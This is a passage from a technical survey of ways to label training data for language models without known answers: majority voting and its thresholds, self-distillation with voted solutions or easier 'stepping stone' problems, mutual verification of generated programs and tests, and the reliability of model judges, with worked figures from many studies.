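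The uncertain problems make up 31% of the set but supply most of the wrong labels. Over the whole set, the vote labels $0.91 \times 29{,}434 \approx 26{,}800$ problems and gets 13% of them wrong, or about 3,480. Among the uncertain problems it labels $0.72 \times 9{,}218 \approx 6{,}640$ and gets 31% wrong, or about 2,060. That is 59% of all the wrong labels. The remaining 1,420 or so belong to the 20,216 problems on which at least seven of eight attempts agreed, so about 7% of the nearly unanimous answers were wrong as well. (These are estimates, because the published percentages are rounded.)

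Two other papers report the same pattern. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply as problems get harder. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), which used the related model Qwen3-4B-Base, the chance that the most common answer was right fell almost linearly as its vote count fell.

Training on voted answers can improve a model even when some of them are wrong, but it can also make the model worse. In *Better, Faster* (2026), voted labels worked slightly worse than true answers but still brought an average gain of 6.14%. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* fine-tuned a vision model on its own votes about charts, and the model's single-attempt accuracy on chart types outside the training set fell by 8 to 19 points in all five runs.

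### What a strict threshold costs

The obvious precaution is to accept a vote only above some level of agreement. Chen and colleagues' figures show what this would have cost on their problems:

| Votes required | Problems labelled | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 26,800 | 3,480 | 13% |
| 7 of 8 | 20,200 | 1,420 | 7% |

The stricter rule removes about 2,060 wrong labels and 4,580 right ones. It also leaves only problems that the model already answers the same way nearly every time. This restriction matters most when a model learns from its own attempts. If the votes come from a stronger teacher model, the threshold selects problems that the teacher answers consistently, which may still be hard for the student.

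More attempts make a threshold more reliable even where they make the vote worse. In the example where the right answer has probability 0.35 and a wrong one has 0.45, suppose the developer accepts an answer only if at least half of 32 attempts give it. The wrong answer reaches 16 votes about 35% of the time and the right one about 6% of the time. Otherwise, the developer drops the problem. With thousands of attempts, the wrong answer's share settles near 45%, so the developer almost always drops the problem. But if the wrong answer had probability 0.6, it would usually pass the threshold however many attempts the developer made.

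*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agreement threshold of one half on invented problems. Qwen3-4B wrote 5,000 problems with answers, and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on them by reinforcement learning, averaged 53.0% on four mathematics and science tests. Dropping the problems on which fewer than half of the attempts agreed left 4,034 and raised the average to 55.1%. Keeping only the problems whose most common answer matched the one the model had written while inventing them left 2,926 and gave 57.2%. The order stayed the same when every training set had 893 problems, with averages of 50.9%, about 53% and 54.2%. The model has more information while constructing a problem than when solving it from the finished text, so its original answer is partly separate evidence. Low agreement on an invented problem may also mean that the question is ill-posed, in which case dropping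 it loses nothing useful.

Semi-CoT, a method from He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, sets its threshold on entropy instead of the leading answer's share. If answer $a$ gets a share $s_a$ of $K$ attempts, the normalized entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_a s_a \log s_a$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when all attempts agree and 1 when all differ. The method accepts a question if $H$ is at most some $\delta$ and keeps the shortest trace that reaches the most common answer. He and colleagues prove that at least a fraction $K^{-\delta}$ of the attempts then give that answer. With three attempts and $\delta$ below 0.63, that is more than half. They also argue that accepted answers are more often right, but they assume that accuracy rises as entropy falls, so the evidence for the claim has to come from the experiments.

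On GSM8K, the method accepted 81 of 90 questions, and 74 of those 81 answers (91%) were right. Plain voting was right on 89% of the full sample of 100 questions, so the threshold improved accuracy very little. The gain was larger on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, where 34 of 35 accepted answers (97%) were right, against 86% for plain voting. He and colleagues used the accepted traces as worked examples in the prompt, not for fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 89% to 90% on GSM8K and from 90% to 92% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. It fell from 88% to 86% on AQuA. Each of these changes amounts to one or two questions.

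### The voted solution as context

In supervised fine-tuning, the student copies the traces that the vote selected. On-policy self-distillation uses a solution differently. It starts with two copies of the same model. The student copy sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher copy, whose parameters stay fixed, sees the problem and some extra context, originally a reference solution. It writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and gives, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For an attempt $y$ of $N$ tokens and context $c$, the loss is

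$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The student never sees $c$ and never learns to reproduce it word for word.

Without a reference solution, the developer can use one of the model's own attempts as context. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) uses an attempt that reached the most common answer, provided that more than half of the attempts reached it, and trains only on the attempts that reached a different answer.

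*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) does not use the threshold. Its method, CANON, samples 32 attempts per problem and finds the most common answer. Among the attempts that reach that answer, CANON picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. It gives this solution to the teacher copy and trains the student on all 32 attempts.

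To find out which part of the context matters, Gkountouras and colleagues varied that alone. The table shows the average single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on AMC 2023, a high-school competition, and on GPQA-Diamond. In each case, the model trained on the test questions without their answers.

| What the teacher copy sees | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 66.0 | 43.9 |
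| An empty placeholder | 66.6 | 44.8 |
| The voted final answer only | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| A voted solution to a different problem | 69.9 | 47.7 |
| The voted solution | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| A solution checked against the reference answer | 76.9 | 62.5 |

The voted solution was almost as useful as a checked one on AMC, but the checked solution was much better on GPQA, where the vote was right on only 62% of the questions. Training on the AMC questions alone also improved the model's accuracy on questions it hadn't trained on, raising it from 32.5% to 39.5% on AIME 2024.

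Supervised fine-tuning on the same voted solutions raised the AMC score by only 1.4 points, to 67.4%, whereas using them as context raised it by 10.5 points. The training set was tiny, with 83 problems, and fine-tuning on millions of traces might compare better.

CANON's gains depended on the state of the vote. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results for single problems from three models:

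- Where the most common answer was right but had less than half of the attempts, accuracy rose by 21.5 points (239 problems).
- Where it was right with at least half, accuracy rose by 4.3 points (875 problems).
- Where it was wrong with less than half, accuracy rose by 2.6 points (338 problems).
- Where it was wrong with at least half, accuracy fell by 3.0 points (41 problems).

A vote threshold of one half would exclude the 239 problems with the largest gains. In a test on AMC, this threshold lowered the final score from 76.5% to 72.1%. Weak votes were wrong more often than right here, but using them as context did no harm on average. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and compares right and wrong traces both as context and as text for supervised fine-tuning.

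### STONE: voting on easier problems

Chen and colleagues' own remedy, STONE, keeps the vote but moves it to problems where it is more reliable:

1. The model attempts every problem eight times. Problems on which at most six attempts agree go to the next step.
2. For each of these, the model writes three easier related problems, called stepping stones, and attempts each of them eight times. A stone is eligible if at least six attempts agree, if agreement is higher than on the original problem, and if its answer differs from the most common answer to the original. At most two stones per problem remain.
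3. The teacher copy sees the original problem together with the stones and their worked solutions, minus the final answers. The student copy sees only the original problem. Training then uses the loss given above.

In one case, the original problem asked for the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, and only three of eight attempts agreed. The stones asked for the sum of the cosines and the sum of their squares, which are 0 and 3/2. A stone's answer must differ from the original's because a stone with the same answer is usually the original reworded, and its solution would pass the unreliable voted answer on to the teacher copy.

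Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model. A problem is a chain of $k$ steps. The solver gets each step right with a probability between $\frac{1}{2}+\gamma$ and $\bar p$, independently of the other steps, and two attempts give the same final answer only if they agree on every step. Two results follow:

- Two attempts at the whole problem agree with probability at most $\bar p^k$. Among $K$ attempts, the chance that any two agree is at most $\binom{K}{2}\bar p^k$.
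- On a single step, the chance that the same wrong answer gets at least a share $\tau$ of $K$ attempts is at most $e^{-2K(\tau-\frac{1}{2}+\gamma)^2}$.

For example, if each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that any two of eight attempts at a 30-step problem agree is at most $28 \times 0.8^{30} \approx 3.5\%$. On a single step, the right answer gets at least six of eight votes about 80% of the time, while a wrong answer does so less than 1% of the time.

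This explains why some hard problems have no usable vote, but not why a usable vote is so often wrong. The simple model assumes that wrong answers scatter. Among the uncertain problems that Qwen3-4B did label, 31% of the votes were wrong, and on one of them six of eight attempts made the same mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude systematic errors. Finding out whether the model also makes systematic errors on the stones therefore requires testing it.

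Their evidence on this is fairly good. Before any selection, agreement averaged 0.77 on the stones and 0.54 on the original problems, although part of that gap arises because they had picked the originals for low agreement. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solve and assess the 27,563 stones that Qwen3-4B had written in thinking mode. By its assessment, 78% of the stones used in training were well-posed and correctly answered, against 27% of the rejected ones. The share for training stones was similar whether the vote on the original problem was right (78%), wrong (81%) or absent (76%). This audit is a model's judgement, but the same model solved 93.5% of the harder original problems that had numeric reference answers.

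*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses reference answers to support the general idea. It builds labels for larger tasks from the answers to easier parts. In its Bash experiments, the accuracy of these labels fell from 90.6% in the first round of training to 80.6% in the third, while the accuracy of labels that the model produced directly fell from 7.9% to 0.5%.

Chen and colleagues tested STONE itself by training two Qwen3 models on the problems selected in step 1, with different contexts but otherwise the same recipe. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

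| Model and mode | Before training | Reference solution | Own voted solution | Stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 74.9 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 41.0 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 43.6 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 66.3 |

In thinking mode, the three contexts score within about half a point of each other. Without thinking mode, the stones score 8 to 13 points higher than the other contexts, including reference solutions. On Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model, STONE and the reference solutions were again within about half a point of each other in both modes. Every method's scores are somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each test, which can't be identified without an answer key.

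Surprisingly, easier problems help more than the correct solution, even though they don't make the teacher copy a better solver. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-4B solved 46% of a sample of the uncertain problems with no context and 47% with the easier problems, compared with 80% with its own voted solution and 91% with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues suggest that a full solution ties the teacher's probabilities to one path, which the student can't see, while worked examples help the teacher copy score the student's own steps. This fits earlier findings, summarized in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), that a supplied solution can pull the teacher's probabilities towards itself and can lower the probability of words a model uses to reconsider.

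The student's style changed accordingly. Before training, 35% of Qwen3-4B's non-thinking answers to competition problems contained "Wait". The share was 30% after training with reference solutions and 71% after STONE. The answers also became longer, though STONE's students remained the most accurate at similar lengths. STONE may mostly bring habits from thinking mode into non-thinking mode. The same 4-billion-parameter model already scored 74.9% with thinking on, so it could have improved from 41.0% to 54.2% with thinking off without learning any new mathematics.

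No experiment compares STONE with CANON directly. The closest comparison is the column for the model's own voted solution, which resembles CANON except that the final answer is missing. It suggests that CANON's simpler approach does no worse than STONE in thinking mode but much worse in non-thinking mode. CANON also needs less compute, since it reuses the attempts from the vote. In STONE, writing and solving the stones for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode took 127 GPU-hours, while training took 17.

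STONE never determines the answer to the original problem, and both methods train a model on its own attempts. Moshkov and colleagues could not have used either method to choose which of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to train another model on.

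## How can programs be checked without known outputs?

If a teacher's solutions are programs, a developer can also run them to pick out the correct ones. A program gives an output for any valid input, so the developer can compare two programs on as many inputs as necessary without knowing the right output for any of them.

Agreement on many inputs is much stronger evidence of correctness than agreement on one final answer. Two attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the same wrong number by coincidence, especially if the answer is a small integer. Suppose two programs with unrelated bugs give the same output on half of all inputs. They match on all of 50 independent inputs with probability $0.5^{50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. If two programs do match on all 50, either both are correct, they share a mistake, or the inputs happen not to trigger their bugs.

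Disagreement between programs also puts a lower bound on a model's error rate. If every input has only one right output, two programs that differ on any input can't both be correct. So if a model's programs are wrong with probability $e$, two of them disagree with probability at most $2e$, and $e$ is at least half the rate of disagreement. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses such disagreements to measure error. For the average task, its measure identified about two thirds of the incorrect programs.

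### CodeT: programs and tests that support each other

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used agreement to choose one program from many. Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, wrote 100 programs and, separately, up to 500 tests for each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Codex had to guess the correct output for each test.

CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group $S$ with $|S_x|$ programs that pass $|S_y|$ tests gets the score

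$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|$$

and CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score. One task asked whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 programs passed the same 218 tests, for a score of 13,298. Another 30 programs passed 226 tests, for a score of 6,780, but they wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. Counting tests alone would have picked the wrong group.

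CodeT raised single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% with the strongest Codex model. Choosing from the largest group of programs with matching behaviour, without using the guessed outputs, gave only 55.1%, so the guesses helped even though some were wrong.

The method assumes that wrong programs rarely behave alike. With a weaker Codex model, the top group was wrong on 53 tasks for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task.

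### rStar-Coder: sixteen programs on fifty inputs

CodeT picks an answer to a single task. *rStar-Coder* (2025), from Microsoft Research Asia and two universities, applies the same idea to training data on a large scale:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives an expert-written competition problem with its reference solution, and writes a new problem that tests similar skills. The new problem has no solution or tests.
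2. GPT-4o writes two small programs for the new problem. The generator produces random inputs of any requested size, and the validator checks whether an input obeys the limits in the problem statement.
3. The generator runs at sizes from 1 to 100,000, and the validator removes illegal inputs.
4. QwQ-32B writes 16 solutions, each with a reasoning trace and a program.
5. All 16 programs run on the same set of at least 50 inputs. If enough of them give identical outputs on the whole set, the method accepts both the outputs and the programs that produced them.

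The last step is called mutual verification. The method uses a generator because GPT-4o tends to write small inputs when asked for them directly. Most of those inputs had a size of at most 100 and none exceeded 1,000, so they would rarely expose a program that is correct but far too slow.

Normally, at least 60% of the programs must agree, which means 10 of 16. For problems based on hard ones from the competition site Codeforces, the threshold drops to 40%, or 7 of 16. Seven is not a majority, so the other nine programs may all contradict the accepted outputs, and in an eight-to-eight split both sides would pass. The lower threshold keeps some hard problems, but it weakens the check where the teacher is most likely to be wrong.

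Of the 1,565,632 invented problems, 380,560 (24%) survived. The rest may have been flawed or too hard for QwQ-32B. The surviving problems had 2.25 million traces, an average of about six each. That is below the minimum of seven, so some problems must have had fewer than 16 usable programs or lost traces to another filter. The final dataset keeps only the trace with the fastest program for each invented problem.

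It also includes about 200,000 traces for the original expert-written problems. The correct outputs for these problems came from the reference solutions, but for the hardest ones the developers kept QwQ-32B's traces even when every program failed. The table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct performed after training on different parts of the data. LiveCodeBench contains recent competition problems, and USACO 2025 contains 12 problems from a US programming olympiad.

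| Training data | Traces | LiveCodeBench | USACO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.4 | – |
| Expert-written problems, one trace each | 37,700 | 40.8 | 0.5 |
| Expert-written problems, 16 traces each | 603,000 | 54.7 | 10.4 |
| Expert-written part of the dataset | about 200,000 | 49.7 | – |
| Invented part of the dataset | about 380,000 | 46.8 | – |
| Whole dataset | 580,000 | 57.3 | 16.2 |

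Training on the invented problems alone raised the student's score by 29 points, but training on the expert-written ones gave a higher score with about half as many traces. The invented problems may have been less useful per trace because some had wrong labels, or because they were less interesting. Adding them was still a better use of about 600,000 traces than writing 16 traces for each expert problem.

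*rStar-Coder* also reports that the 7-billion-parameter student beat its teacher on USACO 2025, scoring 16.15% against 15.62%. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 12 problems, so the difference is one successful attempt out of 192.

### How often are the agreed outputs wrong?

The developers tested mutual verification on 64 problems with reference solutions, comparing the voted outputs with the correct ones. Of 3,150 outputs, 96.8% were right. When GPT-4o instead wrote inputs and outputs without running any program, only 12.7% were right. This mostly shows that a language model is bad at predicting what a program would print without running it.

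The 96.8% is the share of individual test outputs that were correct. Each of the 64 problems has about 49 outputs, so roughly 100 were wrong. These errors could all be in two problems, leaving the other 62 with perfect tests, or every problem could have at least one.

A bigger limitation is that experts wrote all 64 problems. Such problems usually have a clear statement and a solution, but the invented problems the method is intended for may have neither. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both kinds of problem. Its method takes a separate vote on the output for each input, then selects the program that best matches the voted outputs, giving more weight to large inputs. On 500 existing problems with known outputs, the vote among eight programs gave the correct output for 94.7% of inputs. The selected programs passed 92% of the reference tests, but only 85% of the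 programs passed all 20 tests for their problem.

Wu and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 invented problems by hand and judged 90.0% to be well defined. The selected program and the voted outputs were each correct for 87.3%. One technical fault, which left the expected output empty, caused 94% of the wrong outputs. A simple filter now removes such cases, so the final data should be cleaner than the sample. It also helped that they had already dropped about 37% of the invented problems because GPT-5 failed every voted test, which suggests that either the problem or the vote was faulty.

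Their experiments also compare training on selected programs with training on unchecked ones, a comparison that was missing for PromptCoT 2.0. A 7-billion-parameter student model scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench after training on selected programs for 64,000 invented problems, and 47.0% after training on unchecked programs.

### When most programs misread the statement

Mutual verification compares programs only with one another, not with the intended meaning of the problem, so it can favor a shared misreading. One HumanEval task asks for a list to be sorted in ascending order if the "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. This means adding the first and last numbers, but CodeT's top group had four programs that added up the whole list. The correct group came second with three.

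| Input | First plus last | Correct output | Whole sum | Output after misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 3, odd | 1, 2, 3 | 6, even | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 6, even | 4, 2, 1 | 7, odd | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3, 2, 5 | 8, even | 5, 3, 2 | 10, even | 5, 3, 2 |

Suppose a developer runs 16 programs for this task on 50 random lists, and 11 of the programs add up the whole list while 5 are correct. The two readings give different outputs whenever the numbers between the first and last have an odd sum, which happens for about half of the lists. The 11 programs agree on all 50 lists, so they pass the 60% threshold. About 25 of the accepted outputs are wrong, and all 5 correct programs count as failures. A student model then learns from a trace based on the wrong reading, and anyone who later uses the outputs as tests will reject correct programs.

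Running the programs on 1,000 lists would produce about 500 wrong outputs and the same verdict. Using more inputs makes it less likely that programs with different mistakes will give the same outputs, but it can't separate programs that make the same mistake. Using more than one teacher helps a little. In a test by Wu and colleagues, voting among four programs from one model gave the right output 89.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for two programs from each of two models.

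### Bugs that the inputs miss

Programs can also agree because the inputs are too easy. The accepted outputs are then right, but some of the accepted programs are wrong.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 students independently wrote their own versions of the same missile-defence program. They replaced the students with coding agents, which made 69 attempts using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed an entry test of 200 random inputs, and Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 on a million more. Twenty-seven never failed, and the other 21 each failed at least once. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

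The main cause was a mistake in one check required by the specification: whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest containing circle has radius 2, while the circle through all three has radius 2.5. The mistake appeared across agents and languages, and in 81 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

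Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, mostly because the vote could overrule one very bad program. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. But a mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million has only about a 2% chance of showing up among 50 random ones, so mutual verification would usually accept the faulty programs along with the correct ones. It might then keep a faulty one because it was fastest.

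*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 competition problems and 12 models. Programs failed together more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary inputs. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if they had failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from one model, as all 16 programs in *rStar-Coder* do.

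Tests with known outputs can also miss bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports 589 faulty programs, across 74 problems, that had passed the official tests. One printed 3 instead of 2 for the input 3. Among the bugs with a specific label, the most common kind was a missing special case.

### Problems with several right outputs

Comparing programs assumes that correct ones give the same output. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, discuss an exception. A program must replace the question marks in one string with letters so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. For "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are right. Two correct programs may therefore disagree, and mutual verification will discard the problem if the correct programs split into groups that are too small. *Scaling Agentic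 Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), which builds tests for problems with known solutions, drops only the inputs on which too few of the solutions agree.

GPT-4o also did poorly on this task. Only 7% of its programs were correct, while 23% shared the same wrong behaviour, so a vote would have picked a wrong program.

The proposed remedy is to have the model solve related problems that probably need a different algorithm. Here, one new problem asks for all valid replacements, and another gives a completed string and asks for every possible value of the second string that could have produced it. If the programs for these two problems are consistent with each other, the list of all valid replacements can be used to check the original programs. This process selected the correct program despite its 7% share. Across two benchmarks and three models, when such a check succeeded, the probability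 of choosing a correct program was 16% higher than with other methods, including tests written by the model.

This should work best against errors in the algorithm, but a misreading of the statement could carry over to the new problem. In the sorting task, a model that wrongly takes the sum over the whole list might make the same mistake when it works backwards from the sorted list.

### Writing tests without a reference program

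CodeT used tests to choose a program, but a developer may want the tests themselves, for example to check later attempts or to use as rewards in reinforcement learning. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, propose a method called ConVerTest for problems that have only a written description:

1. The model writes outlines of tests, each with a situation and an input but no expected output.
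2. It completes each outline several times, and the most common completion becomes the test.
3. Separately, it writes several programs. For each one, it also writes questions about possible faults, answers them, and revises the program if it finds any.
4. Every program runs on every test. As in CodeT, programs that pass the same tests form a group, but the score is the number of tests times the square root of the number of programs. This makes it harder for a large group of mediocre programs to win.
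5. One program from the top group becomes the stand-in for a reference solution. The method keeps the tests that this program passes and discards the others.

Taherkhani and colleagues tested this on two sets of Python problems, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. They had reference programs for both but used them only for evaluation, counting a test as valid if the reference program passed it. The table shows the percentage of valid tests.

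| Model | Problems | Tests written in one step | After voting (step 2) | After filtering (step 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3.3-12B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 35 | 51 | 90 |
| GPT-5-Mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 61 | 72 | 86 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 62 | 76 | 91 |
| Gemma-3.3-12B | LBPP | 38 | 53 | 84 |
| GPT-5-Mini | LBPP | 70 | 77 | 84 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | LBPP | 54 | 73 | 88 |

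The filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests. The remaining tests were almost as thorough as before, since the share of the reference program's lines they ran fell by at most two percentage points. Without the questions and revisions in step 3, the stand-in program was wrong more often, so the filter discarded more valid tests in all six cases.

Between 9% and 16% of the final tests were still invalid. Each was kept because the stand-in program passed it, but the reference program failed it, so the test and the stand-in program contained the same error. Such errors probably come from the problem description, the only thing the tests and programs have in common. Of 100 invalid tests that Taherkhani and colleagues examined, 28 required behaviour that the description did not specify, 27 got the described logic or its edge cases wrong, and 12 were based on an ambiguous or incomplete description.

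## Can a language model judge a solution without an answer key?

Running a program exposes some of its mistakes, but a written solution in mathematics or chemistry has to be read. When there are hundreds of thousands of traces, developers usually use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether each solution is correct. The judge is given the problem and the solution, typically reasons in writing, and ends with a yes or no.

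A judge can find some mistakes without knowing the right answer. The trace that put the restaurant bill at 96 dollars leaves out the appetizer, so it doesn't quite answer the question. Another trace might state that 20% of 90 dollars is 16 dollars, which is false. A third might reach 108 dollars in its steps but give 90 dollars as its answer.

### The checks behind UQ

Nie and colleagues wrote prompts for these kinds of mistakes when they built UQ, their benchmark of unanswered Stack Exchange questions:

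- Cycle consistency: the judge sees only the answer and guesses what the question was. It then compares its guess with the real question. For the 96-dollar trace, the guess would probably leave out the appetizer.
- Fact and logic check: the judge looks for false statements, miscalculations and faulty reasoning.
- Correctness: the judge decides whether the answer is accurate and complete.

In the full pipeline, an answer must pass all three checks in this order. Each check consists of three calls, all of which must return a positive verdict.

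Nie and colleagues tested the checks on 500 model-written answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. About 13% of the answers were right. When they simply asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was correct, 13.3% of the answers it accepted were right, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. The pipeline raised that share to 20% with Claude and 31% with OpenAI's o3. Accepting only answers that passed the pipeline with both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the best result, 40%, but rejected three quarters of the right answers.

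That combination gave the correct verdict on 85.4% of the answers, but a judge that rejected every answer would have been correct on 87%.

At least one model's answer passed the pipeline for 144 of the 500 unanswered questions. Human reviewers checked 91 of these questions and confirmed a correct answer for 10. The true share may be somewhat higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, and the judges couldn't search the web to check them.

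### How many accepted solutions are right?

These questions were extremely hard, and a teacher is right far more often on typical training problems. Let $b$ be the share of solutions that are right before any filtering. The judge accepts a right solution with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Then a share $bt$ of all solutions is right and accepted, and a share $(1-b)f$ is wrong and accepted. The precision, or the share of accepted solutions that are right, is

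$$\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f}$$

With $b = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, this is $0.27/(0.27+0.21)$, or about 56%. One call to this judge nearly doubles the share of right solutions, but almost half the solutions in the training set are still wrong.

The developer can call the judge $v$ times and require a unanimous yes. If the verdicts on a solution are independent, $t$ becomes $t^v$ and $f$ becomes $f^v$, so the ratio of right to wrong solutions among those accepted is

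$$\frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{t}{f}\right)^v$$

Each call multiplies the ratio of right to wrong solutions by $t/f = 3$, so five calls raise it from 3:7 to about 104:1, a precision of 99%. But only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the right solutions pass all five calls.

But verdicts from the same model on the same text are hardly independent. Suppose that 20% of the wrong solutions contain a mistake that this judge never notices, and that each call accepts any other wrong solution with probability 0.125. A single call still accepts $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 30\%$ of the wrong solutions. Five unanimous calls accept 20%, because the overlooked mistakes pass every time. If the verdicts on right solutions remain independent, precision is $0.177/(0.177+0.140)$, or 56%, the same as for a single call. The extra calls discard a third of the right solutions without improving precision.

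This case is rather pessimistic because a judge is probably also consistent about many right solutions. If it always accepts 80% of them and accepts the rest half the time, five calls give a precision of 63%.

This table compares the formula for independent calls with Nie and colleagues' results for real judges. The last column is calculated by applying the formula to each judge's single-call acceptance rates.

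| Judge | Precision, one call | Precision, five unanimous calls | Five calls if independent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 15.2% | 15.6% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.9% | 15.8% | 24% |
| o3 | 22.0% | 26.5% | 78% |

In a single call, o3-mini accepted about 82% of the wrong answers. Requiring five calls to all accept an answer reduced this to 76%, whereas five independent calls would have reduced it to 37%. The stronger o3 gained more precision from repetition, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 50% to 14%.

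Different judges also make the same mistakes, as models do when they vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

### Which mistakes judges miss

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions on 12 benchmarks without reference answers. The judges recognised right solutions fairly well, with $t$ mostly above 0.7. How well they spotted wrong solutions depended heavily on which model had written them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

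In the formula, $f$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. With $b = 0.3$ and $t = 0.9$ as before, a judge with $f = 0.83$ raises the share of right solutions from 30% to only 32%. A strong teacher makes fewer errors to begin with, but the judge then removes few of the errors that remain.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weaker models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well throughout.

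Judges also reject more correct solutions when the problems are hard. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and on hard problems their own solution is more often wrong. The judge had made such a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The judge's solution serves as the answer key, so a judge that makes the same mistake as the teacher will accept the teacher's wrong answer. As judges became more capable, the average of their two success rates on hard mathematics problems (correct solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected) levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

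In most other measurements, judges also accept too many wrong solutions. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) found the same tendency in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. One judge in their survey accepted 33.6% of the wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of the right ones when comparing them with a reference answer. They also found an exception. A model trained to score mathematics solutions accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong solutions in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot.

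Newer judges are better but still make mistakes, particularly on proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 flawed proofs, and that a majority vote over five judgements didn't help.

### Do models go easy on their own solutions?

A developer without a second strong model may have to let the teacher judge its own solutions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared this with other arrangements across 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured each judge by its gain, the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share of all solutions that were correct before filtering. The judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ has a gain of 26 percentage points in a single call.

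Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Judges accepted more wrong solutions the more closely their own solutions resembled those they were judging. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work, since 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's contained phrases such as "let me check". A second check would then find little that the first had missed.

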